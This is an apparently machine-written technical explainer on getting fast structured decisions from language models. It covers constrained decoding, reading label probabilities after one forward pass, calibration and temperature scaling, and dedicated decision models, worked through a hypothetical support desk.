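# Fast structured decisions: specialising a general language model or building a separate small one

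## What a structured decision is and the four ways to get one

A structured decision is a choice from a fixed list of answers: yes or no, one of several options, or a level on a scale. Software makes huge numbers of these decisions. Mail servers filter spam, and support desks assign each ticket to a team. AI agents, which use a language model and tools such as a browser or a command line to carry out a task step by step, repeatedly decide which tool to call, whether the last step worked, and whether to stop.

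For years, developers who needed such a decision about a piece of text trained a small classifier on labelled examples. Later, they could also ask a large language model and extract the answer from its reply. In the autumn of 2026, two other routes drew a lot of attention. One takes the answer from a general language model before it generates any text. The other uses a separate, usually much smaller model that only returns a probability for each allowed answer.

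Any single decision of this kind is simple. But according to OpenAI's *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026), applications make many of them, and the delay and cost add up.

### Three types of question

*SO-Arena* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for models that make structured decisions, defines a decision as *x* = (*s*, *q*, *C*). The state *s* is the information the model is given, such as a message, a database record or the history of an agent's actions. *q* is the question, and *C* is the list of allowed outcomes with a description of each. The model returns a probability for every outcome in *C*, and the probabilities add up to 1. The definition doesn't specify how the model produces these probabilities, so it fits very different kinds of model.

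The three types differ only in the shape of *C*, and a single support ticket can show all of them. Jevals' *What is Jev?* (2026), an explainer on a site that benchmarks these models, records the answers that one of them, TypeSafe AI's Jev, gave for such a ticket. The customer's third payout of the week had bounced, and they had two contractors to pay by Friday.

- Yes or no: is the customer asking for a refund? The model put the probability of yes at 0.07.
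- Choice: which of four teams should take the ticket? Billing got 0.97.
- Score: how frustrated is the customer, on four levels from calm to angry? The third level, "frustrated", got 0.66.

An agent's decisions are of the same types. In another of the recorded examples, a coding agent is about to run a git command that force-pushes its own version of a branch over the shared one. Whether the command can overwrite work that other people rely on is a yes-or-no question, and Jev put "yes" at 0.91. What to do about the command is a choice between running it, asking a person and blocking it. Jev put "ask" at 0.50 and "block" at 0.49, a near tie that would be lost if a program received only the winning answer. *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a report on the site Newsroom America, gives an example of a score from the monitoring company Datadog, which rates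 the risk of shell commands that agents write.

With the choice type, the probabilities must add up to 1 over the listed options, so one team still gets the highest probability even when a ticket belongs to none of the four. Jevals advises adding an "other" option for this reason. Li and colleagues tested for this problem by deleting the correct option and checking whether each model could detect that it was missing.

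Scores pose a different problem, because several probabilities have to be turned into one number. Li and colleagues take the most probable level. Jev reports the expected level, which is the average of the levels weighted by their probabilities. For a restaurant review with 0.69 on "mixed" (level 1) and 0.31 on "positive" (level 2), the expected level is 1 × 0.69 + 2 × 0.31 = 1.31. The average is useful for sorting a queue of tickets because it separates those with the same most probable level. But averaging treats the step from calm to mildly annoyed as equal to the step from frustrated to angry, and ordered levels aren't necessarily evenly spaced.

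A question with few possible answers can still be hard. "Does this patch fix the bug?" is a yes-or-no question, but answering it can take an expert an afternoon. TypeSafe AI's *Introduction* to Jev recommends asking only questions that a knowledgeable person could answer in a few seconds, and splitting harder ones into parts whose answers ordinary code can combine. Code also handles the steps that don't need judgement. In a refund example that AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026) describes, the model estimates only whether the customer is asking for money back, while the application checks whether the customer is eligible and applies the refund limit.

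### How a language model arrives at an answer

A language model works on tokens rather than letters or words. A token is a chunk of text about the size of a short word or a piece of a longer one. In English, 800 tokens are roughly 600 words. The model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, often a hundred thousand or more.

A forward pass is one run of the input through the model. The model takes in the whole prompt and produces a score for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula converts these scores into probabilities, which are the model's estimates of how likely each token is to come next. After "The capital of France is", "Paris" gets nearly all of the probability.

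To generate text token by token, the software around the model picks one token from that list, adds it to the end of the input and runs the model again. If a developer wants four answers about a ticket in JSON, a standard text format for passing data between programs, the reply might be 25 tokens long, so the model has to run about 25 times. The first run takes the most computation because it processes the whole ticket, and the later runs reuse most of that work. The runs can't happen in parallel because each needs the token that the previous one produced. If the model reasons in writing before it answers, there may be hundreds more runs. Output tokens also cost about five times as much as input tokens for ordinary language models, according to *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026), by TypeSafe's founder.

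In principle, most of this work is avoidable for a structured decision. If the prompt lists the teams as A, B, C and D and stops exactly where the answer should begin, the first forward pass gives a probability for each letter. The decision can be read from those probabilities, and everything after that only turns it into text.

After its main training, a language model is good at continuing text but little else. Post-training is further training that makes it useful for a particular purpose. For chat models, much of this training rewards replies that human raters prefer, or outputs that a program can check, such as the solution to a maths problem. Almeida, who worked on such methods at OpenAI, argues that this is the wrong target for software that needs decisions, and that a model for decisions should instead learn to give probabilities that reflect how likely each answer is to be correct.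 He sells such a model, but the distinction between these training targets is real and needs its own term.

### Calibration

Calibration is how closely the probabilities a model assigns to its answers match how often those answers are correct. For a well-calibrated model, about 80% of the answers assigned a probability of 80% are correct, and the same holds at 60% or 95%.

Calibration is different from accuracy. Suppose nine in ten tickets at a support desk go to billing, and a model answers "billing, 90%" to every ticket without reading it. The model is perfectly calibrated but useless for sorting. The opposite failure is more common: a model is right nine times out of ten but reports 99% confidence every time. It sorts well, but the desk can't tell which tickets it got wrong. If the model's confidence in each answer reflected how likely that answer was to be right, the desk could let software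 act on the confident answers and pass the rest to a person. Almeida makes this point central to the case for Jev, arguing that a model that succeeds 95% of the time cannot automate a task if it gives no indication of when it fails.

A developer can get a probability from a general model by asking it to write down how sure it is or by reading the probabilities of the answer tokens, but neither method is fully dependable. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) review the earlier research on both in *System1-Arena*, a benchmark that compares general models with models built for decisions. Large models can have well-calibrated token probabilities on multiple-choice questions. After post-training to follow instructions, however, the written estimates can be better calibrated than the token probabilities, though they are still often overconfident.

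So a model can have good probabilities after pretraining and lose some of their quality in the post-training that makes it pleasant to talk to. Whether further post-training can restore that quality, and what that would require, matters a good deal when comparing general and specialised models. *S1Arena-MM* (2026), a benchmark for decisions about images and video, offers early evidence that post-training for decisions mainly improves the probabilities.

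### Four approaches

Jevals compares a trained classifier, a language model that returns structured text, and Jev by the training data each needs and what happens when someone wants a new answer. The table below adds answer reading, which takes the probabilities of the answer labels from a general model after one forward pass.

| Approach | What the user must build | Labelled examples for training | When the labels change | What comes back |
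|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting a general model | A prompt, an answer format, code to check the reply | None | Edit the prompt | Text |
| Answer reading | A prompt that stops where the answer begins, code to collect the label probabilities | None | Edit the prompt | A probability for each label |
| Task-specific classifier | A training set and a small trained model for each decision | Hundreds to many thousands | Relabel and retrain | A score for each label |
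| Decision model | A request listing the questions and allowed answers | None from the user | Edit the request | A probability for each answer |

Most developers start with prompting, because it takes an afternoon and works with any model on the market. The general model writes its answer as text, and the developer's code reads it. Vendors can force the text into a given format, but the answer may still be wrong. *Decision Models* (Münch, 2026), a developer's account of using such models in automated workflows, warns that this can happen even when the JSON is valid.

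Answer reading uses the same general model and much the same prompt, but the model doesn't write out an answer. It requires access to the token probabilities, which a developer has when running an open model (one whose weights anyone can download). With a closed model, access depends on what the vendor exposes. Chen and colleagues used this method on open models, with letters as labels for choices, digits for score levels, and "yes" and "no" for the rest.

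The task-specific classifier is the oldest of the four approaches and the only one that needs training data from the user. A support desk with years of tickets may already have plenty, since every ticket a person routed is a labelled example. But the classifier is harder to update when the categories change. If the desk splits its billing team into payments and invoices, someone has to relabel a good sample of the old billing tickets before retraining can start. With the other three approaches, someone only has to rewrite two lines of text.

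A decision model keeps that flexibility but does not generate text. Its maker trains it once, on a wide range of questions, so that it can answer new ones from a description of the options. The maker supplies the training data instead of the user, and spreads the cost over every customer. Vendors often call these "System One" models, after the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's name for fast, automatic judgement. Willison (2026), in *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM*, prefers the plainer term "decision model".

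"None" in the table's third column slightly understates the work involved in those three approaches. Any model's answers should be tested on a few hundred cases with known right answers before software acts on them, and tested again whenever the labels change. Editing the labels takes minutes, but retesting takes longer.

### A support desk with a million tickets

An invented but ordinary case makes the comparison concrete. A company's support desk receives one million tickets a month, about 23 a minute around the clock. With earlier messages and account details included, the average ticket is 800 tokens long. The desk needs four answers about each:

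- which team should take it (a choice among billing, technical, account, sales and other);
- how urgent it is (a score from 1 to 5);
- whether the customer is asking for a refund (yes or no);
- whether a person must see it before anything happens (yes or no).

Unlike the others, the last question depends on the desk's policy on matters such as legal threats or large sums, which isn't in the ticket. Someone has to write that policy into the question or train a classifier on past cases where staff applied it.

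That makes four million answers a month. A method that answers all four questions in one pass over each ticket processes 800 million tokens of ticket text. One that starts again for each question processes 3.2 billion, unless it can store and reuse its work on the ticket. Instructions and descriptions of the options add more tokens.

Errors also add up. If each answer is right 95% of the time, the desk gets 200,000 wrong answers a month. If errors were independent, about 185,000 tickets, nearly one in five, would have at least one. In practice errors tend to cluster on the confusing tickets, so the number would be lower. Some errors also do more harm than others. Sending a ticket to the wrong team delays it, but failing to pass a ticket to a person when it needs one may lose the customer.

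A company that sells AI models could serve a desk like this with a general model it already has or with a small model trained separately, and the question is which does better for the money. OpenAI's Decisions API takes the first approach, using the general model GPT-6 Luna, and Jev takes the second. Microsoft-Decision-1 falls between the two, because Microsoft made it by post-training Qwen3.5-9B, a small open general model.

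A lab with a general model has already done the expensive training that gave the model its knowledge of language and the world, and it can reduce the computing for each decision by not generating text. But a forward pass through a large model still takes far more computing than one through a small model. The small model has to make up for having less of that knowledge. If the main benefit of separate training is better probabilities, as *S1Arena-MM* suggests, its value to the support desk depends on how the desk uses them. The desk might gain a lot if it sends doubtful tickets to a person, but it gains little if it acts on the top answer every time.

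## Prompting a general model for structured output

To route a ticket this way, the support desk's developer writes a prompt containing the ticket, the question and the list of teams, with a line about what each team handles. The developer sends the prompt with a JSON schema, a machine-readable description of the replies that the desk's software will accept. The schema requires one field, `team`, whose value must be `billing`, `technical`, `account`, `sales` or `other`. While the model writes, the vendor's server blocks any text that would break the schema. The desk's code then parses the reply into values a program can use. If the reply is `{"team": "billing"}`, the ticket goes to billing.

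Developers once worked without the blocking step, asking for JSON in the prompt and trying again whenever the reply didn't parse. When OpenAI added the feature to its API in August 2024, Willison noted that open-source tools such as jsonformer and llama.cpp could already enforce a format on open models. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* reported that a new version of GPT-4o matched complex schemas in 100% of the company's tests, against less than 40% for an older GPT-4 model. OpenAI had also trained the new model to understand schemas better, so enforcement wasn't the only difference. According to *Structured outputs*, a glossary entry by the vendor Klu, Anthropic's customers relied on a workaround until late 2025, defining a tool whose inputs were the fields they wanted and forcing the model to call it.

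### Constrained decoding on one ticket

In constrained decoding, the server first converts the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for what may follow any partial reply. At each step, it masks the tokens that would break the grammar by setting their probabilities to zero. It then divides the remaining probabilities by their sum so that they add up to 1, and picks a token from those that remain.

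Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, give the formula. For an allowed token *s*,

P_constrained(*s*) = P(*s*) / *Z*

where P(*s*) is the model's own probability for the token, given everything before it, and *Z* is the total probability of all the allowed tokens at that step. Every other token gets zero.

Take the ticket from the customer whose third payout of the week bounced. The reply has to begin with `{"team": "`, so the model has no real choice until it reaches the name of the team. Suppose it would then give these probabilities to the next token:

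| Next token | Before masking | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| billing | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| payments | 0.30 | 0 |
| account | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| refunds | 0.05 | 0 |
| technical | 0.03 | 0.05 |

The probabilities of the allowed tokens add up to 0.65, so the server divides each by 0.65. "Payments" almost certainly meant the billing team, but masking depends only on spelling, so it splits the 0.30 from "Payments" among all the allowed teams in proportion to their probabilities.

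The 0.12 on "account" could cause a worse mistake. Some of that probability may be for "accounting", which many models would write as two tokens, "account" and "ing". The mask lets "account" through because it matches an allowed answer, then blocks "ing", so a billing problem goes to the team that resets passwords. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, call this kind of masking myopic because each step checks only whether the next token is legal. Listing the exact labels in the prompt removes most of the risk, since the model then puts nearly all of its probability on words the grammar allows.

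The desk can rely on the form of a complete reply but not on its content, and a reply that reaches its length limit can still break off halfway. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, tested small open models on function calls, where a model must choose a function and fill in its arguments. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B wrote valid JSON every time without schema enforcement, and adding it left their share of correct calls unchanged at about 55%. For Qwen3-8B, enforcement raised valid replies from 84.5% to 100%, but correct calls only from 52.0% to 57.5%. Mistral also called a function in more than half of the cases where none was appropriate.

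Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, gives an example of an error that no parser would catch. The request was for a 30-minute meeting with Leo. The model produced a valid calendar entry with the right date, time and attendee, but a length of 180 minutes.

### Whether a forced format lowers accuracy

In Ray's calendar test, enforcing the schema appears to have caused most of the errors. Qwen2.5-1.5B got 91.5% of 200 requests right when the prompt only asked for JSON, and 48.0% when the server enforced the same kind of object. Every reply was valid in both cases, and almost all the failures under enforcement were wrong durations. But Ray tested only very small models, with at most 3 billion parameters (learned numbers).

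Verma separated the effect of asking for JSON from the effect of enforcing it, using 200 grade-school maths problems and five runs per condition. The percentages of correct answers were:

| Model | Free text | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9 | 95.1 | 93.9 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.8 | 79.5 | 75.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9 | 80.5 | 55.2 |

Verma concludes that the request does little harm and that enforcement does most of the damage. Lee and colleagues conclude the opposite from tests of six open models on competition maths, graduate-level science and logic puzzles. On average, the request alone lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points, and enforcement lowered it by another 1.6. The disagreement about enforcement comes largely from Verma's result for Llama. For the other two models, Verma found that enforcement lowered scores by one to four points, which isn't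 far from Lee and colleagues' average.

The recent closed models Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano did better, losing little or nothing when Lee and colleagues asked for a format. With JSON enforced, their scores ranged from 2 points below free text to almost 8 above it. But enforcing XML, another data format, cut GPT-5.4 nano's maths score by 59 points. Enforcement can also hurt very large models. In *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026), a benchmark of data formats, it lowered Hermes-4-405B's first-try accuracy from 92.5% to 35.0%, though it raised the accuracy of another model, which had failed completely without it, to 75%.

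These losses seem surprising, because Nguyen and colleagues proved that masking can't make a correct answer less likely if the grammar allows it. Masking divides the probability of each token in that answer by a number no greater than 1, so the probability of the whole answer stays the same or rises. On the example ticket, masking raised the probability of "billing" from 0.50 to 0.77.

The proof counts an answer as wrong if software can't extract it, so "payments" is a failure. Accepting "payments" as meaning billing would give the unconstrained model a score of at least 0.80, and by that standard the mask made results slightly worse. The proof also assumes that the constraint doesn't change the model's reasoning. A schema that applies from the first token can stop a model from writing out its working, which would hurt its performance on a maths problem and might explain Llama's result. This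 explains Ray's calendar test less well, because that task needs little working and the unconstrained replies were already valid. Perhaps the decoder blocked harmless variation in spacing or field order and forced the model to produce an unfamiliar sequence of tokens, but Ray's experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

For the support desk, the risk is probably smaller than the worst of these figures suggests, because most of the tests involve several steps of reasoning and routing a ticket usually doesn't. Limiting the answer to a list of five teams also rules out some wrong answers, as well as fixing the format. Nguyen and colleagues found that restrictions of this kind gave the most consistent gains, up to 17.4%, mainly on a puzzle where the model joins the last letters of several names and the schema fixes the length of the answer. Ray's true-or-false logic questions are the most similar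 to the desk's yes-or-no questions. On these, enforcement lowered the share of replies that contained the right value from 36.8% to 33.3%, but raised the share that software could use from 27.2% to 33.3%.

When a decision needs reasoning, the model can reason in free text first and put only the final answer into the schema. Lee and colleagues found that this recovers most of the lost accuracy, whether the model reasons before replying or a second request reformats a free-text answer. Both methods require the model to write more text.

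### Why short answers can take a long time

The time that one request takes is roughly:

latency = network time + time to read the input + (number of output tokens × time per output token)

A busy server adds waiting time. The formula also counts one step too many, because the pass that processes the input already produces the first output token, but the difference is small.

Assume 50 milliseconds (ms) for the network, 100 ms to read the ticket and its instructions, and 10 ms per output token. Token counts vary a little between models, but the desk's options look like this:

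| Reply | Output tokens | Latency |
|---|---|---|
| The word "billing" | 1 | 160 ms |
| `{"team": "billing"}` | 7 | 220 ms |
| All four answers in JSON | 25 | 400 ms |
| 300 tokens of reasoning, then all four answers | 325 | 3,400 ms |

The JSON wrapper adds 60 ms to a one-word answer and carries no information, since the desk already knows the brackets and the field name. Some servers insert these forced tokens without running the model for each one, which saves part of that time. Reasoning takes much longer, 3 seconds in this example, and the desk's software discards the reasoning text.

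Whether this delay matters depends on the application. Customers who write to a support desk won't notice 3 seconds. In *Frontier quality at 1% of the cost*, Gibson and Elmalaha describe a classifier at Airbnb that screens content before publication and has to return a score within 200 ms. At the speeds assumed here, that is enough time for five output tokens. Voice systems have a little more time. Gradient Labs, which builds customer-service agents for banks, told OpenAI that it gets 500 ms latency from GPT-5.4 mini and nano, and that this is fast enough for natural conversation.

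Enforcing the schema also takes some computation, though less than it once did. Verma expected it to halve the number of tokens a server could generate per second. On a current engine, it slowed the server by a factor of 1.05 to 1.27.

Capping the length of a reply can save time, but it can also cut off the answer. Qwen3-8B scored 0.08% on Verma's maths test with a limit of eight tokens, because it almost never reached a result, and 93.18% with a limit of 1,024.

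### Probabilities that the model writes down

The easiest way to get a probability from a model's text output is to ask for one. The developer adds a field such as `confidence` to the schema, allows whole numbers from 0 to 100, and places it after `team` so that the model has already chosen a team when it writes the number. The desk could instead ask the same question ten times and count how often each answer appears, but that takes ten times as many replies.

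A model generates a stated probability as text, like the rest of its reply. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) says that a model has learned "how people express confidence, not how often they are right". According to *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026), post-training on instructions and human ratings tends to push stated confidence further towards certainty.

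The same work found that models carry fairly accurate internal information about whether they are right, but that this information has almost no connection with the confidence number they write. Both appear inside a model as directions in a space of many dimensions, and the two directions were nearly at right angles. *Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) traced the inflated numbers in two models to a compact set of components in the middle and later layers. Adjusting those components while the model ran improved its calibration substantially. A developer can only do that with access to the model's internals, which a closed model's API doesn't give.

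For small models, the written number may be useless. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, when simply asked for a percentage, gave nearly the maximum more than 90% of the time, whether or not they were right. The desk could learn from past tickets that answers marked "95" are right 80% of the time and rescale the number, but right and wrong answers would still have the same number, so the desk couldn't use it to choose which ones to check.

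Larger models aren't reliably better calibrated. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang et al., 2026) asked 15 leading models for their confidence and scored them with the Brier score, the squared distance between the stated probabilities and the true outcomes, where lower is better. The most accurate model wasn't the best calibrated, and several models did worse than a baseline of calibrated random guessing despite reasonable accuracy.

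For example, suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions, is right 60% of the time and always gives its chosen answer a probability of 95%. Its squared error is 0.05² when it is right and 0.95² when it is wrong, which averages 0.36. Always giving 50% would average 0.25, so the model's probabilities are worse than that even though its answers are better than chance.

### Cheap improvements

The easiest way to save time is to shorten the reply. Single letters can replace field names and team names if the prompt explains them. Cutting the desk's four answers from 25 tokens to 15 would save 100 ms at the assumed speed.

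The desk also has to decide whether to ask its four questions in one request. A combined request takes 400 ms, and because the model generates the answers in order, an early mistake can influence the later ones. Four requests sent at the same time would each finish in about 220 ms, but the model would have to process the ticket four times.

Prompt caching reduces that reading. As a model reads a prompt, it computes intermediate results for each token, which it needs to process later tokens. The server keeps these results after the reply is complete. If another request starts with the same tokens, the server loads the stored results and the model reads only the rest. Each token's results depend on all the tokens before it, so the server can reuse results only up to the first difference between the prompts, and if the prompt opens with a date, none of the results after it can be reused once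 the date changes.

The desk should therefore put its instructions, team descriptions and examples first and the ticket after them. If the fixed part has 1,200 tokens and the ticket 800, the model reads 800 new tokens instead of 2,000. When several requests concern the same ticket, the question should come last so that they can reuse the cached ticket too. Caching shortens only the reading time, because the model still has to write every output token. The cache also doesn't carry over to another model, which is why LiteLLM, a tool that distributes requests among models, can keep a conversation on the model that handled its first turn. Verma found that caching can change the text a model generates, so the desk should test with caching on.

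Batching means running several requests through the model together. In Verma's tests without a schema, Qwen3-8B wrote 1,155 tokens a second across 8 simultaneous replies and 4,387 across 32. Total output nearly quadrupled, while each reply slowed by only about 5%. The support desk can't do much batching alone, because it gets 23 tickets a minute, and if each takes 400 ms, its server would usually be handling one ticket or none. A vendor can fill its batches with requests from many customers, and the desk could batch a backlog that nobody is waiting for.

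Adding solved examples to the prompt shows the model how the desk separates its categories, for instance whether a failed payout counts as billing or technical. Caching keeps the added processing low. Examples help less with reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues found that they mostly helped models follow the expected pattern, and in tests by Lee and colleagues, most of the accuracy loss caused by formatting remained even with examples.

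A cheaper general model may also need different instructions. Quesma's *Tau² Benchmark* describes how the company rewrote the long policies in a test of customer-service agents as clear, step-by-step instructions for GPT-5-mini. The model's success rate rose by 22%, and the number of tasks it failed on both attempts fell from six to three.

In *Matching a Frontier Model at 7% of the Inference Cost*, Nambiar (2026) adapted the instructions to each model on a banking benchmark, because different models can fail in different ways when given the same prompt. One configuration also passed difficult situations to a larger model. Nambiar compared three budget settings by their success on held-out tasks, which were not used to adapt the instructions, and by the end-to-end cost of running the models.

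The 7% in the title covers only inference, not the developer's time, which could outweigh the savings for a company with few requests. The method also requires a way to tell successful runs from failed ones. The support desk can do that for routing, because staff leave a record when they move misrouted tickets to the right team. It would be harder for urgency, because nobody records the correct score.

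However, Gibson and Elmalaha found that small open models often miss subtle distinctions that matter for Airbnb's policies, and they doubt that rewriting could make any instructions detailed enough to prevent every common-sense error.

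## Reading the answer from a general model without generating text

In constrained decoding, the server masks the forbidden tokens and computes a probability for every allowed team, then picks one team and discards the probabilities. Answer reading keeps all the probabilities and generates no text. This is the easiest way to specialise a general model for decisions because it requires no further training. With an open model, it takes a prompt and a few lines of code.

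### One ticket with four options

The prompt contains the ticket, the question and the options, each with a short label. It ends exactly where the answer would begin:

```
[text of the ticket]
Which team should take this ticket?
A: billing
B: technical
C: account
D: sales
Answer:
```

One forward pass then gives a log-probability for every token in the vocabulary. This is the natural logarithm of the token's probability, so it is 0 for a certain token and more negative for less likely ones. Chen and colleagues write *z*_k for the log-probability of label *k*, and turn the values for the allowed labels into probabilities with the formula

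*p*_k = exp(*z*_k) / Σ_j exp(*z*_j)

The exponential function undoes the logarithm, and the sum runs over the allowed labels only. For the customer whose third payout of the week bounced, suppose the model gives these log-probabilities:

| Label | *z*_k | exp(*z*_k) | *p*_k |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (billing) | −0.30 | 0.741 | 0.77 |
| B (technical) | −2.50 | 0.082 | 0.09 |
| C (account) | −2.00 | 0.135 | 0.14 |
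| D (sales) | −5.00 | 0.007 | 0.01 |

The four labels have 0.965 of the total probability. The other 0.035 is on tokens such as "The", which might have started a reply in words. Dividing each label's probability by 0.965 makes the four sum to 1, as dividing by *Z* did in constrained decoding.

A developer should check that sum before dividing by it. If it were 0.05, the formula would still produce four probabilities that add up to 1, but the model would almost certainly have written something else, perhaps a refusal or a request for more information. Often the cause is a prompt that ends too early, without the special marker that chat models need at the start of each reply.

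The model runs once and the software never picks a token to add to the input, so there are no output tokens. With the timings assumed for text replies, reading the answer takes 150 ms, compared with 160 ms for generating the single word "billing". It therefore saves almost no time over a one-word reply, and its main advantage there is that it gives probabilities. It saves much more time over a 25-token JSON reply, which takes 400 ms, or a few hundred tokens of reasoning.

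The method also works with models that don't generate text from left to right. DiffusionGemma, an open model, refines a whole passage over several steps. Chen and colleagues ran it for only one step and read the label probabilities at the blank where the answer belonged.

### Several questions about the same ticket

The desk has four questions about each ticket. If the ticket comes before the question, all four prompts start with the same 800 tokens, so the server can process those tokens once and reuse the result through prompt caching. With 60 tokens for each question and its options, the model reads 800 + 4 × 60 = 1,040 tokens instead of 4 × 860 = 3,440. The server can process the four questions at the same time because none depends on another.

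A developer who controls the server can even fit all four questions into one forward pass. The pass produces next-token scores at every position in the input, although text generation uses only those at the end. The prompt can therefore list the four questions, each with its own place for an answer, and the program can read the scores at those four places. To keep the questions from influencing each other, the developer has to hide the earlier questions from the model while it processes a later one, but keep the ticket visible.

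With either method, a mistake on one question can't affect the next, whereas it can when a model writes four answers into one JSON object. But the separate probabilities don't show how the answers are related. Suppose the model gives 0.6 to "the customer wants a refund" and 0.5 to "a person must see this ticket". Multiplying them gives 0.3 for both being true, which is right only if the two are independent. If the tickets that need a person are mostly refund requests, the true figure is closer to 0.5. A support desk that needs the combined probability should ask the model a single question that covers both.

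The drawback of putting the ticket first is that most language models then process it before seeing the question. A short summary of all four questions, placed before the ticket in the fixed instructions, may help. The server can cache these instructions too, because they are the same for every ticket.

### Biased labels and split labels

A model may favour a letter regardless of which option it labels. This could be because "A" is a common word in English, for example, or because the letters may not appear equally often in the multiple-choice tests in the model's training data. An option's position in the list can also affect the model's choice.

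Suppose a payout failed after the customer changed their bank details, so either the billing team or the account team could reasonably take the ticket. When billing is option A and account is option B, billing gets a probability of 0.70. When the options are swapped, billing gets 0.46 and the ticket goes to the account team.

The simplest remedy is to run both orders and average the results, which gives billing 0.58. Five teams can appear in 120 orders, but the developer can put every team in every position once with only five, by moving the top team to the bottom of the list each time. The server has cached the ticket, so the model only has to process the question and the options again. A ticket whose answer changes with the order is also a good one to send to a person.

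Correcting for label priors costs less per decision, because the desk measures the model's preference for each letter only once. It runs a few hundred tickets with the teams in random order and averages the probability of each letter. With four teams, every letter should average 0.25. If the average for letter *k* is *b*_k instead, the corrected probability is

*p*′_k = (*p*_k / *b*_k) / Σ_j (*p*_j / *b*_j)

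If the averages were 0.40 for A, 0.20 for B, 0.25 for C and 0.15 for D, the correction on the example ticket would lower billing from 0.77 to 0.65 and raise account from 0.14 to 0.19.

The order of the options has to be random. If billing were always A and half of the tickets really belonged to billing, A should have a high average, and dividing by it would remove real information about how common billing is. A common shortcut is to replace the ticket with "N/A" and see which letter the model gives the highest probability, but this has a similar weakness, since billing may be a sensible guess when there is nothing to read. The correction also assumes that the bias towards a letter is about equally strong on every ticket, while reordering the options measures it on each ticket separately.

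Models built for decisions can have these problems too. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026) lists position and ordering bias among the threats to their robustness, and dependence on the set of options among their calibration problems. The ratio of *p*_A to *p*_B is exp(*z*_A − *z*_B), so the other options affect it only through *z*_A and *z*_B, which the model computes from a prompt that lists every option. Adding a refunds team as E can therefore change the relative probabilities of billing and account, even though neither description has changed.

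Using letters as labels also avoids the problem that team names may split into several tokens. If the desk had teams called "account access" and "account closure", both names might begin with the token "account", and one forward pass would give only one probability for both. To score a whole name, the program has to multiply the probability of each token given the ones before it. If "account" gets 0.30 and "access" then gets 0.60, the name gets 0.18. Longer names tend to score lower simply because more probabilities are multiplied together. The model also has to process every name.

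Numbers can also be split. On a scale from 1 to 10, "10" may be two tokens, and the probability of "1" then covers both the lowest level and the highest. Chen and colleagues use the digits 0 to 9, which avoids this problem for scales of up to ten levels. Even short labels have variants, since "yes", "Yes" and "yes" with a space in front are usually different tokens. The program should add up their probabilities, or the developer can write a prompt that makes one form much more likely than the others.

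### Overconfidence and temperature scaling

A model's probabilities can also be far too close to 0 or 1. Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, gave its chosen answer a probability of at least 0.999 on 87% of Chen and colleagues' questions, but its accuracy was 73.9%, so at least about 15% of those near-certain answers were wrong. Other models are less extreme. Qwen3.8-27B had an average confidence of 81.4% and an accuracy of 70.2%.

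Temperature scaling corrects this with a single number, *T*, which divides every log-probability before the formula turns it into a probability:

*p*_k = exp(*z*_k / *T*) / Σ_j exp(*z*_j / *T*)

*T* = 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and a higher *T* brings them closer together. On the example ticket, *T* = 2 lowers the probability of billing from 0.77 to 0.54 and raises that of account from 0.14 to 0.23. Temperature scaling keeps the ranking the same, so it never changes which team gets the ticket.

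To choose *T*, the desk tries a range of values on a few hundred tickets with known answers and keeps the value that gives the lowest Brier score. Another common measure is log loss, the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct answer. Log loss penalises confident mistakes especially hard.

Temperature scaling can separate answers that look equally certain. Suppose "yes" beats "no" on the refund question by 7 units of log-probability for one ticket and by 12 for another. The probabilities are 0.9991 and 0.999994, which both round to 1.00. With *T* = 4 they become 0.85 and 0.95. Rescaling couldn't separate right answers from wrong ones for the small models that wrote nearly the same confidence number for both. It also works poorly if an API rounds its probabilities before returning them, because rounding can remove the differences.

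But *T* corrects only the average level of overconfidence, so one value won't suit a model that is badly overconfident about legal threats and well calibrated on everything else. On a yes-or-no question, scaling also leaves the tickets in the same order of confidence, so it can't help the desk decide which ones to check first. The desk has to fit *T* separately for each question, and again whenever the model, the prompt or the labels change.

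Chen and colleagues' formula has no temperature, so their results for open models don't include this correction. They found that purpose-built models were better calibrated, but part of that advantage might disappear for a user who has a few hundred labelled examples to fit *T*. A user with no labelled examples can't fit *T*, and so has more to gain from a model whose probabilities are well calibrated without it.

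### Questions that need reasoning

A model that answers in a single forward pass can't write down intermediate steps. This matters little for routing a ticket, but it can be a serious limitation when the answer depends on comparing several invoices or tracing a fault through a log. Splitting such a question into simpler ones, as TypeSafe AI recommends for Jev, avoids some of the difficulty.

The alternative is to let the model reason in text and read the label probabilities at the start of its final answer. Chen and colleagues had to do this with OpenAI's open gpt-oss models, which can't turn reasoning off. They also gave four other open models limits of 128 to 2,048 reasoning tokens per question. Higher limits improved the accuracy of all four, and the 2,048-token limit raised Qwen3.8-27B from 70.2% to 75.6%. But a low limit could make a model less accurate than it was with no reasoning.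 With 128 tokens, DiffusionGemma fell from 69.7% to 56.3%, perhaps because the limit often cut off its reasoning before it reached a conclusion.

However, reasoning made Qwen3.8-27B's probabilities worse. Its average confidence rose from 81.4% to 97.4%, far more than its accuracy did, and its Brier score worsened from 0.391 to 0.430. This is probably because the reasoning usually ends by naming an answer. The label probability then measures how predictable the final letter is after that reasoning, without accounting for the chance that the reasoning was wrong.

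### OpenAI's Decisions API

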